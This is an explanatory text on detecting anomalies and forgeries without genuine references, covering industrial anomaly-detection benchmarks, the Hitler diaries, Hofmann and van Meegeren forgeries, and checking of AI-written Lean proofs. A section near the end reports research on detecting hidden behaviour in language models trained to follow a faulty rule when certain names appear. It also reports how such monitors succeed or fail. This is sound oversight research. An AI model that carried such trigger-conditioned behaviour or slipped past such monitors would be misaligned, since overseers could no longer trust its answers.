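In the third experiment, Weatherford and colleagues also asked professionals about the tools they used at work. Those who normally used digital aids, such as document scanners or face-matching software, accepted about 12 percentage points more impostors than those who didn't. These users didn't have the aids during the test, and they made up only 62 of the 403 professionals in this analysis. They may have differed from the others in other ways, or they may have come to depend on the tools. The researchers also suggest that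 once a scanner has confirmed that a document is genuine, a checker may look less carefully at whether the face belongs to its owner.

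## Benchmarks of anomaly detection with few or no normal examples

Programs can often tell damaged factory goods from normal ones after seeing one normal example or none. On the best-known public benchmark, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect sorting) is now about 0.94 with no normal images of the product, 0.98 with one and 0.999 with a few hundred. The document examiners and identity checkers always had a reference, but anomaly detection researchers can vary the number of normal examples and measure the effect.

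However, these programs have learned from huge numbers of other pictures. Even when given no normal images, they are more like a shop assistant who has handled many other currencies than someone who has never seen money.

### Learning from good items only

A factory usually has thousands of good screws, few faulty ones and no complete list of the ways a screw can be faulty. One-class learning trains only on the good ones. The program models how the normal items are distributed and flags anything too far from them.

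Suppose an inspector measures the length and head width of four good screws in millimetres: 20.0 by 5.0, 20.1 by 5.1, 19.9 by 5.0 and 20.0 by 5.2. A new screw's anomaly score is its distance from the nearest good one:

√(difference in length² + difference in head width²)

A new screw of 20.1 by 5.0 scores 0.1. Another measures 20.3 by 5.6, and its nearest neighbour is the good screw of 20.0 by 5.2, so it scores √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Every good screw is within 0.15 of another good one, so the inspector sets the threshold at 0.25 and rejects the second new screw.

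Suppose someone had put a faulty screw of 20.3 by 5.5 among the good ones by mistake. The rejected screw is only 0.1 from it, so its score falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and it passes. The mistake hides only similar faults, since a screw of 19.0 by 5.0 still scores 0.9. If the score were the average distance to the two nearest neighbours, the rejected screw's score would fall only from 0.52 to 0.30, and the inspector would still reject it.

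She can estimate from good screws alone how many good screws a pass mark would reject, but not how many faulty ones it would accept.

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) applied the nearest-neighbour idea to photographs. Its program, PatchCore, divides each normal image into small patches, and a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, converts each patch into a list of numbers. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a typical product yields about 200,000 of these lists, and PatchCore stores a representative subset. A new image's score depends on the patch that is farthest from the stored ones, so one scratched patch is enough to flag a whole bottle as defective.

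Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 images of 15 products and materials, such as bottles, zippers and wood. The collection has about 240 normal training images per category. PatchCore's area under the ROC curve was 0.991, and a larger version reached 0.996. The ordinary version misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images at the best threshold. Choosing that threshold required the test labels, though, which a factory with no known defects wouldn't have.

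### Detecting damage from a description

A program with no normal images can compare a photograph with words. Jeong, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *WinCLIP*, used CLIP, a model trained on images from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase fits the picture. WinCLIP measures how similar a photograph is to phrases such as "flawless bottle" and "damaged bottle", then combines the two similarities into one score:

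damage score = e^(d/τ) / (e^(n/τ) + e^(d/τ))

Here d is the similarity to the "damaged" phrases, n is the similarity to the "normal" ones, and τ sets how sharply the score responds to the difference. If d is 0.26, n is 0.24 and τ is 0.01, the score is 0.88.

The wording made a great difference on MVTec AD.

| What WinCLIP compared the image with | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| "Normal" only | 0.342 |
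| "Normal" and "anomalous" | 0.740 |
| Many words for each state | 0.898 |
| Many words in varied sentences | 0.908 |
| The same, using several crops of the image | 0.918 |

With only a description of normal items, the program did worse than guessing. It began to work when it also had a description of damage, because it could then compare the likelihood of each. PatchCore doesn't need a description of damage because it uses hundreds of photographs of normal items, which define "normal" far more precisely than the word does.

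Some defects can't be recognised from general words. MVTec AD includes metal nuts that are faulty because they are upside down, and a program needs a picture of a normal nut to identify the correct orientation. Jeong and colleagues point out that a hole in a cloth may be damage or part of the design, depending on the product.

"No normal images" means none from the benchmark's own training set. CLIP's training data probably included many web images of bottles and zippers, along with captions describing damage. Some programs in this category were also trained on defects. *Unified Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Matching Cost Filtering* (2025) follows a common protocol that allows training on defective images of other products. These tests therefore show how a program does without reference images of a fairly familiar kind of object, but not how it would do on an unprecedented kind.

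A newer model might have memorised the benchmark's images, which have been public for years. *Deciding Without Pointing* (2026) checked this for Clef-flash, which scored 0.924 on MVTec AD without being given any normal images. Clef-flash's score fell to 0.668 on a newer collection, MVTec AD 2, but WinCLIP's fell further, so Clef-flash's lead over WinCLIP grew by about 0.10. If that lead had come from memorised images, it should have shrunk.

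### What each extra example adds

Several recent methods have improved on WinCLIP and PatchCore. *PSMP-CLIP* (2026) compared six methods that use no normal images, and the best scored 0.940 on MVTec AD. *DuoAD* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.977 with one normal image and 0.986 with four. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports 0.999 with all the normal images and suggests that the benchmark may have little room left for improvement.

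| Program | No normal images | One | Four | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | – | 0.834 | 0.888 | 0.996 |
| WinCLIP | 0.918 | 0.931 | 0.952 | – |
| Best recent result | 0.940 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.999 |

The bottom row combines results from different programs, so it shows what is achievable, not how one program improves. Unlabelled images of the product being tested slightly raised Tang and colleagues' one-image and four-image scores, which were 0.975 and 0.985 without them.

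Jeong and colleagues tested the two parts of WinCLIP separately. Verbal descriptions alone scored 0.918, while normal images alone scored 0.879 with one image, 0.910 with two and 0.926 with four. The descriptions therefore worked roughly as well as two to four normal images. Using both scored higher than using either alone.

Better pretraining can replace many more examples than that. Like PatchCore, AnomalyDINO matches image patches against stored normal ones, but it uses a newer network to describe them. With one normal image, it scored 0.954 in a test in *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (2026), compared with PatchCore's 0.834. That closes about three quarters of the gap between PatchCore with one image and ordinary PatchCore with all the normal images.

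The first few examples add the most. The method in *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* scored 0.964 with one normal image, 0.983 with four and 0.989 with sixteen. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 2.5, 3.0 and 3.2. One image therefore gave about 85% of the d′ from four images, and four gave 93% of the d′ from sixteen. The model of the shop assistant with genuine banknotes predicts 79% and 92%, which is surprisingly close for a model based only on thickness.

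When a program gets a single example, its score also depends on which image that is. The standard deviation across choices of example was about 0.03 for PatchCore but only 0.004 for Tang and colleagues' program.

### Unusual but sound, ordinary but wrong

The high scores on MVTec AD partly reflect the plain backgrounds in its photographs. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced these with random textures, leaving the products and their defects unchanged, and the performance of popular methods dropped by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. On Real-IAD, a much larger collection of 151,050 images, Tang and colleagues' program scored only about 0.85 with one normal image.

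An anomaly detector measures how far an item is from what it has seen, but some of that distance can be unrelated to quality. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Unlocking Dense Vision Foundation Models for Training-Free Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, examined patch descriptions from DINOv3, a recent vision network. About 81% of the variation reflected where in the picture a patch was, so a sound part could look abnormal because someone had turned the object round. Because of this position effect, modelling the different parts of each product separately made detection worse, lowering the area under the curve by 0.029. After they removed the position information, the same step raised it by 0.008. Position was still a useful clue for transistors that always faced the same way.

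The opposite failure occurs when every part looks normal but the whole is wrong. *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* lists missing parts and wrong object counts among the defects that are still hard to detect with its method, because each remaining patch matches a normal one. Similarly, an answer to the question about Abigail's lease could give the wrong total even though every sentence resembles one in a good answer.

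In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Clef-flash scored 0.466 on logical defects, slightly worse than guessing. Adding a sentence about the product's correct composition, without any normal image, raised the score to 0.705. The program could evidently identify what was in the picture but lacked information about what should have been there.

### Showing a language model a normal image

General-purpose language models that accept images can also inspect products, and researchers can give them a normal image or written advice. *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images of 38 kinds of product. The questions cover whether an item has a defect, the defect's type and location, and the product itself.

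GPT-4o correctly judged whether an item had a defect 68.6% of the time when it was also shown a randomly chosen normal image. Guessing would score 50%. People with no special training scored 86.9%, and three anomaly detection researchers scored 95.2%. The human figures are rough because the eight people answered a sample of only 177 questions across all seven question types.

Jiang and colleagues then tested eight models both without a normal image and with the normal image most similar to the item. The table shows six of the models.

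| Model | Right about defects, no normal image | With the most similar normal image |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 76B | 64.3% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.4% | 62.2% |
| InternVL2 40B | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 7B | 58.3% | 55.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 60.3% | 56.8% |

The normal reference image helped some models by up to 4.9 points and hurt others by up to 3.5. LLaVA-1.5 scored at about chance level with or without it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these models couldn't compare two images properly. Adding more normal images hardly helped InternVL2 76B, and with more than eight, its answers to some types of question got worse. The specialised detectors, which compare patches by a fixed calculation, kept improving with up to sixteen images.

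Written advice helped more, but mainly with identifying the type of defect. Experts working with language models summarised what each product normally looks like and which defects it can have, and a program retrieved the relevant summary for each question. This raised accuracy by 5.4 to 6.8 points on average across all question types, and by 17 to 20 points on questions that asked for the type of defect. One model gained 5.6 points on questions that asked whether there was a defect at all, while the other results ranged from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 0.7. The experts had drawn the summaries from the same collections as the test images, so the gain in identifying defect types may be larger than a factory would see.

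The summaries mostly gave the models names for possible defects, which doesn't help a model that hasn't noticed a defect. The sentence about correct composition helped Clef-flash much more because it defined the defect.

Adding a detector's output could make the verdicts worse. When Jiang and colleagues marked the areas that PatchCore found suspicious, InternVL2 40B's accuracy at judging whether there was a defect fell by 4 to 13 points. PatchCore marks something on every image, including the normal ones, and the model apparently treated the marks as evidence of damage. Outlines of the true defects raised accuracy by about 10 points. The model judges that relied on an incomplete record of internet standards made a similar mistake.

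These models date from 2024, and newer ones may compare images better. *RobustMAD* (2026) also objects to multiple-choice questions because real inspections involve open-ended ones. Another successor, *M3-AD* (2026), includes models that reason at length, to find out whether reasoning makes detection more reliable.

### Bad items among the good ones

All the methods that learn from normal images rely on somebody having checked that the images show no defects. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) cites evidence that human inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain types of defect. The paper measures the effect of such mistakes by replacing some of the normal training images with defective ones and retraining six detectors on 15 products.

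| Share of defective images in the "normal" set | PatchCore, detecting defects | PatchCore, locating them | Reverse distillation, detecting defects | Reverse distillation, locating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.875 | 0.929 |
| 4% | 0.873 | 0.819 | 0.854 | 0.915 |
| 8% | 0.863 | 0.811 | 0.850 | 0.920 |
| 16% | 0.847 | 0.797 | 0.840 | 0.920 |

PatchCore became much worse at locating defects, and the first 4% caused most of the decline. This may be because, as in the example with the screws, once a scratched patch is in the store, similar scratches match it and seem normal. The program may still reject the object because of some other patch, so detection suffers less. Reverse distillation located defects almost as well as before, perhaps because it trains one network to imitate another on normal images and keeps no store of individual patches. One of the other methods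 improved at detection, so the effect depends heavily on the method.

Several remedies try to find the bad items automatically. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, had the program guess which training items were abnormal and update those guesses as it learned. This improved results on image, video and tabular data. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that earlier remedies often assume something a factory may not know, such as the share of defective items. Its method can also rank the training images by how suspicious they look, so that a person can check the most suspicious ones and remove any that are defective.

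Ranking is little use to an evaluator who has never seen a genuine item, because whoever checks the ranked items has to recognise a defect. Automatic cleaning also generally relies on bad items being rare or different. If most of the "genuine" banknotes in a collection came from one forger, a program would probably throw out the real ones.

Mislabelled items do less harm when a detector learns from both normal and defective examples. *ISP-AD* (2025) trained a detector on labelled defects and 50,000 to 100,000 fault-free patches, and found that wrong labels had no significant effect. It attributes this to the amount and variety of normal training data, which meant that a few errors hardly moved the boundary between normal and defective. The result is of little help where no labelled defects are available, which is the usual reason for choosing one-class learning.

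### When detection can be learned at all

Benchmarks can't show whether a detector will recognise a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. Theorists have studied this problem as out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs from outside the classes a program learned. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) asked when a finite number of examples is enough to make a program probably approximately correct. They found a condition that every learnable case must meet, and proved that in some settings no method can succeed. They add that the assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in some practical situations.

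Suppose good bolts are 19.5 to 20.5 mm long, and an inspector can measure only length. If faulty bolts can have the same lengths, she can't identify them all, however many good bolts she has measured. If every faulty bolt differs in length from every good one by at least some gap, she can reject any bolt that isn't close in length to a good one she has measured. The smaller the gap, the more good bolts she needs to measure. She needs at least 5 to have one within 0.1 mm of every possible good length, and at least 500 to have one within 0.001 mm. Because the gap could always be smaller, no single number is enough for every case.

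Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that it is too strict to require one number of examples to be enough for every case. They call problems that meet this standard uniformly learnable, and problems where the number may depend on the case non-uniformly learnable. By the looser standard, several of the negative results become positive. The inspector can succeed whatever the gap is, provided she measures enough bolts and gradually tightens her idea of "close". But she doesn't know the gap, so she can't tell when she has measured enough.

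### Looking for unusual processes inside an AI model

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies one-class learning to an AI model's internal activity. A developer first collects answers that people have verified. The detector models the activity that produced them, then flags later answers that came from unusual activity. This could help where an evaluator can't recognise a wrong answer from its text, because the developer needs verified answers only to easier questions.

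*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests anomaly detectors on a Llama and a Mistral model. The models were trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The trusted set contained only Alice-type prompts, all from the easiest quarter of the questions. The detectors had to distinguish Alice-type from Bob-type prompts in the hardest quarter, which used new names.

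One detector measured how far the activity was from the trusted average, dividing each deviation by the normal variation in that direction. A small change in a steady quantity therefore counted for more than a larger change in a variable one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had already used this measure and had likewise fitted it to easy examples and tested it on hard ones.

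The results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the detectors and for the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

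The "best" columns overstate performance, because picking the best detector requires knowing which answers were faulty. Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on science questions, so detectors had little to find. It had learned to do so on population and sentiment, but the average detector was still close to guessing on both.

Across all tasks, the best detector fitted only to the trusted set averaged 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test data did better, reaching 0.936 and 0.791. These detectors would suit a developer who can collect suspicious cases over time, but not one who has to catch the first case.

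The trusted set strongly affects what a detector learns to flag as unusual. In an earlier version of the experiment, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by flagging prompts without it. When Johnston and colleagues introduced the additional names, detection on Mistral got worse or did not improve on every task except one form of arithmetic. The science questions had a separate flaw. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even a properly produced answer to a hard question could look unusual.

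An unusual process can also produce a correct answer, because Bob's rule of thumb sometimes gives the same result as Alice's knowledge. For Mistral, the best detector fitted only to the trusted set separated the two types of prompt about as well when Bob's and Alice's answers agreed (0.860) as when they differed (0.836). It was detecting how the model had reached an answer, so a developer who discarded everything it flagged would also lose correct answers.

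## Case reports of forged documents, forged paintings and AI-written proofs

Experts have several times certified a forgery after comparing it with another forgery by the same person. This happened with the Hitler diaries, a letter about early Mormon history and paintings attributed to Vermeer. Tests of materials, a forger's equipment or a confession eventually exposed the fakes. AI-written mathematics raises a related difficulty, because nobody has a correct proof of an unsolved problem to compare a new one with. But a computer program can check a proof against formal rules, and in November 2026 this allowed mathematicians to certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release.

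Case reports can show how an examiner went wrong, but not how often examiners do, because people mostly write about forgeries that fooled someone and later came to light. They rarely write about bad fakes that a dealer spots immediately, and they can't write about good ones still hanging undetected in museums.

### What each handwriting examiner compared

In 1982 the German magazine *Stern* was secretly buying what its reporter Gerd Heidemann believed were Hitler's diaries. The forger, Konrad Kujau, had also produced letters, notes and signed photographs that were in Heidemann's collection. *Stern*'s staff sent handwriting experts a few separate documents from the collection instead of the diaries.

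Many accounts say that the experts compared Kujau's forgeries with other forgeries by him. DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* (2023), for example, says that some of the comparison samples were Kujau's. This is true of two of the three examiners. Harris's *Selling Hitler* used evidence from the forgery trial and *Stern*'s internal inquiry to establish which samples each examiner had.

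| Examiner | Documents in question | Samples for comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordway Hilton, United States | An announcement about Rudolf Hess and a telegram to Admiral Horthy | Photocopies of three genuine items, and four originals by Kujau | Hitler wrote both |
| Max Frei-Sulzer, Switzerland | The same two | Genuine originals in the Federal Archives, the same four forgeries, and a dossier of copies that Heidemann had put together | Hitler wrote both, without doubt |
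| Herr Huebner, Rhineland-Palatinate police | A photocopy of the Hess announcement, and originals of three other documents | Five genuine originals from the Federal Archives | Hitler almost certainly wrote three and very probably wrote the Hess announcement |

Henke, who was the archivist responsible for Nazi party records at the Federal Archives, confirms the last row in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*. He writes that the archives gave the police genuine Hitler autographs, so forged samples can't explain the police's mistake. Harris suggests that the police rushed a job that looked routine, and that their examiner had little writing to work on. Kujau was also fluent in Hitler's hand, so his writing lacked the tremors that slow copying produces.

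Forged samples help to explain Hilton's mistake. Under a microscope, he noticed that the crossbar of the A in "Adolf" sloped downward in the photocopies but was level in the originals, which was a difference between Hitler's writing and Kujau's. But Hilton believed that Hitler had written all seven samples, and the originals were dated at least four years later than the photocopies, so he took the difference for ordinary variation. He then found that the signature on the telegram matched those on the photographs, which Kujau had also forged.

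The four forgeries misled Hilton because they matched the telegram and widened the range of variation he accepted as Hitler's. Defective items in a "normal" set mislead an anomaly detector in the same way. Neither the police nor *Stern*'s inquiry found that anyone had mixed the samples deliberately. *Stern*'s staff hadn't told Hilton which samples came from the Federal Archives and which from Heidemann. If they had, he might have noticed that the two kinds of crossbar came from different sources.

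The three matching verdicts were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because two of them relied partly on the same four forgeries. Henke writes that after the police report he wasn't surprised to hear that the American and Swiss experts agreed. By then *Stern* regarded the remaining paper and ink tests as only a safety check.

Kujau's success is a single case, so it can't establish Harris's conclusion that handwriting analysis in general is in serious doubt. In blind tests, examiners who had genuine samples seldom accepted an imitation. The police report does show that examiners can accept a forgery even when they have genuine samples.

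### What the paper and the text gave away

No examiner could have compared the volumes with a genuine Hitler diary, because nobody knew of one. The Federal Archives learned of the diaries at the same time as everyone else, when *Stern* announced its find on 22 April 1983. Henke obtained three volumes after the press conference. He explains that Hitler had disliked writing, so the archives didn't have enough of his handwriting for a proper comparison.

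Henke and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, checked the contents instead, working separately to avoid influencing each other. An entry for January 1934 mentioned a law that Germany had never issued. Another gave the justice minister a title he didn't officially hold until four months later. An entry for August 1937 had Hitler, then 48, receiving congratulations on fifty years in the army. Hitler had actually sent those congratulations to General Ritter von Epp.

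After receiving four more volumes of the forged Hitler diaries, examiners found that Kujau had copied much of his information from the Nazi party newspaper and a collection of Hitler's speeches, repeating many of their mistakes. Max Domarus had published the collection after the war, so a diarist writing in the 1930s couldn't have copied from it.

The test of the materials had started much earlier, in July 1982, when the archives sent nine of Heidemann's documents to the federal police, along with some genuine ones. The laboratory was busy with terrorism cases, and its expert didn't report to Henke and Heidemann until 28 March 1983. He told them that at least one sheet might contain a whitener unknown in Hitler's lifetime, but he wanted to consult a paper chemist before deciding. *Stern* went ahead without waiting. Two federal laboratories then found that the diaries' paper, binding and ink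 didn't date from the same time, and that they didn't come from the 1930s or early 1940s. According to DW, the paper was a kind developed in the 1950s. The Federal Archives announced on 6 May that the diaries were forgeries.

The laboratories could do this without a genuine diary, because they needed to know only when manufacturers had begun to make such paper. No genuine 1934 diary is written on 1950s paper, so in a likelihood ratio this one feature outweighs any resemblance in the handwriting. Passing the paper test would have been much weaker evidence of authenticity, because Kujau could have forged the diaries in blank notebooks from the 1930s.

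### A document with no known original

Mark Hofmann, a dealer in historical documents in Utah, used old paper for his forged copy of the "Oath of a Freeman", which he offered for sale in 1985. Men swore the oath to become citizens of the Massachusetts Bay Colony. Stephen Daye had printed it in 1638 or 1639, and it would have been the first English document printed in America. No copy of that printing was known to survive, and historians had the text only from a second printing about a decade later.

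Examiners of the forged "Oath of a Freeman" could test its paper and ink and compare its type with other work from the period, but they had no genuine copy to compare it with. According to Fine Books & Collections' *"Oath of a Freeman" Forgery Acquired for the Grolier Club* (2021), they carried out every conceivable scientific test. None exposed the forgery, and the Library of Congress considered paying $1.5 million for it.

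Jones, in *The White Salamander Murders*, explains why such results are weak evidence that a document is genuine. Each test can detect one kind of forgery. Infrared light, for example, can reveal that someone has added a signature in a different ink. If the document passes, the examiner has learned only that it contains a single ink. George Throckmorton, a document examiner for the Utah attorney general, was amused to read that tests had "proven genuine" another of Hofmann's discoveries, the Salamander Letter. The tests had shown that its paper was made from rags and that its ink followed a nineteenth-century recipe. Anyone with a sheet of old paper and the recipe could have produced the same results.

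Hofmann also prepared for more advanced tests. Kimball (1987), in *The Artist and the Forger*, reports that Hofmann cut blank end sheets from antique books in libraries. To defeat carbon dating, he added carbon from burned seventeenth-century paper to his ink. Carbon dating measures the age of the carbon, not when he put it on the page, so an accurate test could give a seventeenth-century date for ink he had mixed the week before. No test of the materials' age could rule out new printing with old materials.

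A trustworthy provenance, or record of where an object has been, might have settled the question, but Hofmann forged that too. He put a forged oath into a New York bookseller's stock, with a price on the back that imitated the shop's own. He then pretended to find it, bought it and kept the receipt, which named the "Oath of a Freeman". The receipt was genuine, but it proved only that the shop had sold him something with that title.

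Murder detectives exposed the forgery. In October 1985, pipe bombs killed two people in Salt Lake City, and a third injured Hofmann, who soon became the main suspect. In his basement, detectives found a photographic negative that a plate-making company had used to engrave a printing plate for him. Jones links this plate to a second copy of the oath, and writes that Hofmann's New York agents had successfully resisted a subpoena for the first. Fine Books & Collections credits the discovery of the plate with exposing the famous copy. In both accounts, the evidence came from how Hofmann had made the sheets rather than how closely they resembled Daye's printing.

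### Forgeries in the genuine pile

Hofmann also benefited from forged comparison samples. The supposed author of the Salamander Letter, an early Mormon named Martin Harris, had left very little handwriting. Experts compared the letter with one of the few samples, which came from the Mormon church's archives. They didn't know that Hofmann had forged this sample too and traded it to the church years earlier. They relied on the archive's reputation instead of a record of where the sample came from.

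Throckmorton and William Flynn, an examiner from Arizona, uncovered the forgeries by studying a feature that nobody had known to look for. They had one pile of documents from Hofmann and another of ordinary historical papers. Under a microscope, Throckmorton saw that the ink on one of Hofmann's documents had cracked like alligator skin. He asked Flynn to hand him papers without saying which pile they came from, and tried to identify Hofmann's by the cracks. He got the first two right and the next two wrong, so he gave up on the theory.

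Before leaving that day, Throckmorton asked the archivist where the papers in the ordinary pile had come from. Several had come from Hofmann. When the examiners repeated the test with the correct labels, Throckmorton was right every time. The cracks did separate the two groups, but the mislabeled papers in the reference set had made a good test look useless. An evaluator who finds that a promising sign seems to fail on supposedly genuine items should therefore check where those items came from.

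One promissory note provided especially convincing evidence of forgery. Hofmann had forged Joseph Smith's signature on the back of a genuine note, which made it worth ten times as much. The ink on the front was smooth but the ink of the signature had cracked, and the examiners could compare the two on a single sheet.

Flynn still had to show that forgery caused the cracks. He aged some iron-based ink with household chemicals, and it looked old but stayed smooth. Then he found a period recipe that included gum arabic, a thickener, in a book that detectives had also seized from Hofmann's house. Ink with gum arabic cracked after half an hour of treatment with sodium hydroxide. Gum arabic had made Hofmann's ink closer to real nineteenth-century ink, but it also made the ink crack when he aged it artificially. Over two months, the two men examined more than 600 documents, and every important one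 that Hofmann had discovered turned out to be a forgery.

### How one false Vermeer became the standard for the next

Johannes Vermeer's known works included one early religious picture and nearly forty later paintings of secular subjects. Nobody knew of any paintings from the years between. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, who resented critics for belittling his work, decided to fill that gap with a religious painting called *Christ at Emmaus*.

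An expert could hardly object that the painting looked different from the late Vermeers, since a work from an unknown period might well differ. Experts had also suggested that the young Vermeer learned from the Italian painter Caravaggio, and Van Meegeren based his composition on a Caravaggio. The painting therefore fit their theory, which they used as a reference because there were no accepted works from the period.

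The materials also passed as authentic. Van Meegeren removed most of the paint from a seventeenth-century canvas and used pigments that Vermeer could have bought. His main difficulty was that oil paint takes half a century or more to harden enough to resist alcohol. After years of experiments, he mixed the pigments with oil of lilac, phenol and formaldehyde, and baked the painting for several hours. A famous expert certified it, and a major Dutch museum bought it in 1937 for $174,000.

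During the Second World War, van Meegeren painted five more "Vermeers", some of them poor. Kimball explains that experts judged the later finds more by comparison with *Emmaus* than with the long-accepted works. Van Meegeren also sold a study for the head of Christ, which helped to authenticate his later *Last Supper* because the two obviously matched. At his trial in 1947, one expert said the head had reminded him strongly of *Emmaus*. The expert couldn't properly explain why he had accepted the strangest of the paintings, *The Blessing of Jacob*, but told the court that "we slid downwards" from one picture to the next.

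Such a slide can happen without anyone lowering the pass mark. Suppose experts could measure differences in style on a scale, with the genuine Vermeers at 0, and accepted any painting within 1 point of one they had already accepted. A forgery at 2.5 would fail if they had accepted only the genuine Vermeers. But if they had also accepted forgeries at 0.9 and 1.7, it would pass, because it would be only 0.8 from the nearest accepted painting. If they had compared every find only with the works accepted before 1937, the forgery at 0.9 would still have passed, but the other two would have failed.

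The success of the first forgery also made further Vermeers seem more likely. When the court asked the expert whether the stream of new Vermeers had struck him as odd, he said no. Historians agreed that *Emmaus* couldn't be the only one of its kind. In signal detection terms, the forgery raised the apparent share of genuine items. A more lenient criterion is justified if that share really has risen.

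Van Meegeren's forgeries were discovered because he was accused of a different crime. In May 1945, investigators found one of his "Vermeers" in Hermann Göring's collection, and the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He confessed to forgery as his defence. Few people believed him at first, so he painted another "Vermeer" in front of witnesses. Once investigators knew what to look for, X-rays showed older pictures under the paint on some canvases, and chemists found traces of phenol.

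The phenol in the paintings and the cracks in Hofmann's ink had been there from the beginning, but in both cases the decisive test came only after someone suspected a forgery and began to work out how the forger had done it. Even then, a few people insisted that *Emmaus* and the *Last Supper* were too good to be van Meegeren's work.

### Hundreds of new proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model presented results on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A mathematician who opened one of these manuscripts knew what a good proof looks like in general, but had no earlier proof of that result to compare it with.

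OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. A paper can therefore be wrong because of an error made elsewhere. None of the three came with proof code that a computer could check. About 45% of the 722 papers did, leaving roughly 400 without it.

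OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day, when outsiders could have read only a small part of the collection. Three out of 400 would be less than 1%, but this is at most a minimum error rate for those papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the papers, quotes the company's statement that some results without computer-checkable proofs "could have issues".

### Checking by rule

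Most of the code is in Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language for precise definitions, statements and proofs. A program called the kernel checks every step and accepts it only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, a few basic assumptions called axioms, and results the kernel has already accepted.

Suppose a proof replaces a − (b − c) with a − b − c. A tired reader could easily miss the error in a page of expert-looking algebra, but the proof checker's kernel will reject it because the rules turn a − (b − c) into a − b + c. The result depends only on whether the proof is valid, not on how elegant or expert it looks. The checker can therefore use rules that mathematicians agreed on long before, without comparing the proof to an authentic proof of the theorem.

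Lean's kernel checks a proof of whatever statement someone has written down, which may not be the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives two lines of Lean that appear to state this, and Lean accepts them as well-formed. But the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

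People would notice that slip because nobody could prove the false version. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally required a and b to be equal. The resulting statement would be true and much easier to prove than Fermat's theorem, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. Only a person who compared the formal statement with the intended one would notice that the hard part was missing.

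Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

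A human expert in Lean can often compare the statements easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The meaning of the Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

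According to Xena, by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This counts as evidence because if a definition accidentally left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But a definition that was too broad would not make the theorem false, so people still need to read the definitions.

Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Xena's author to look at them, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the proof until the code compiled on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

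### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

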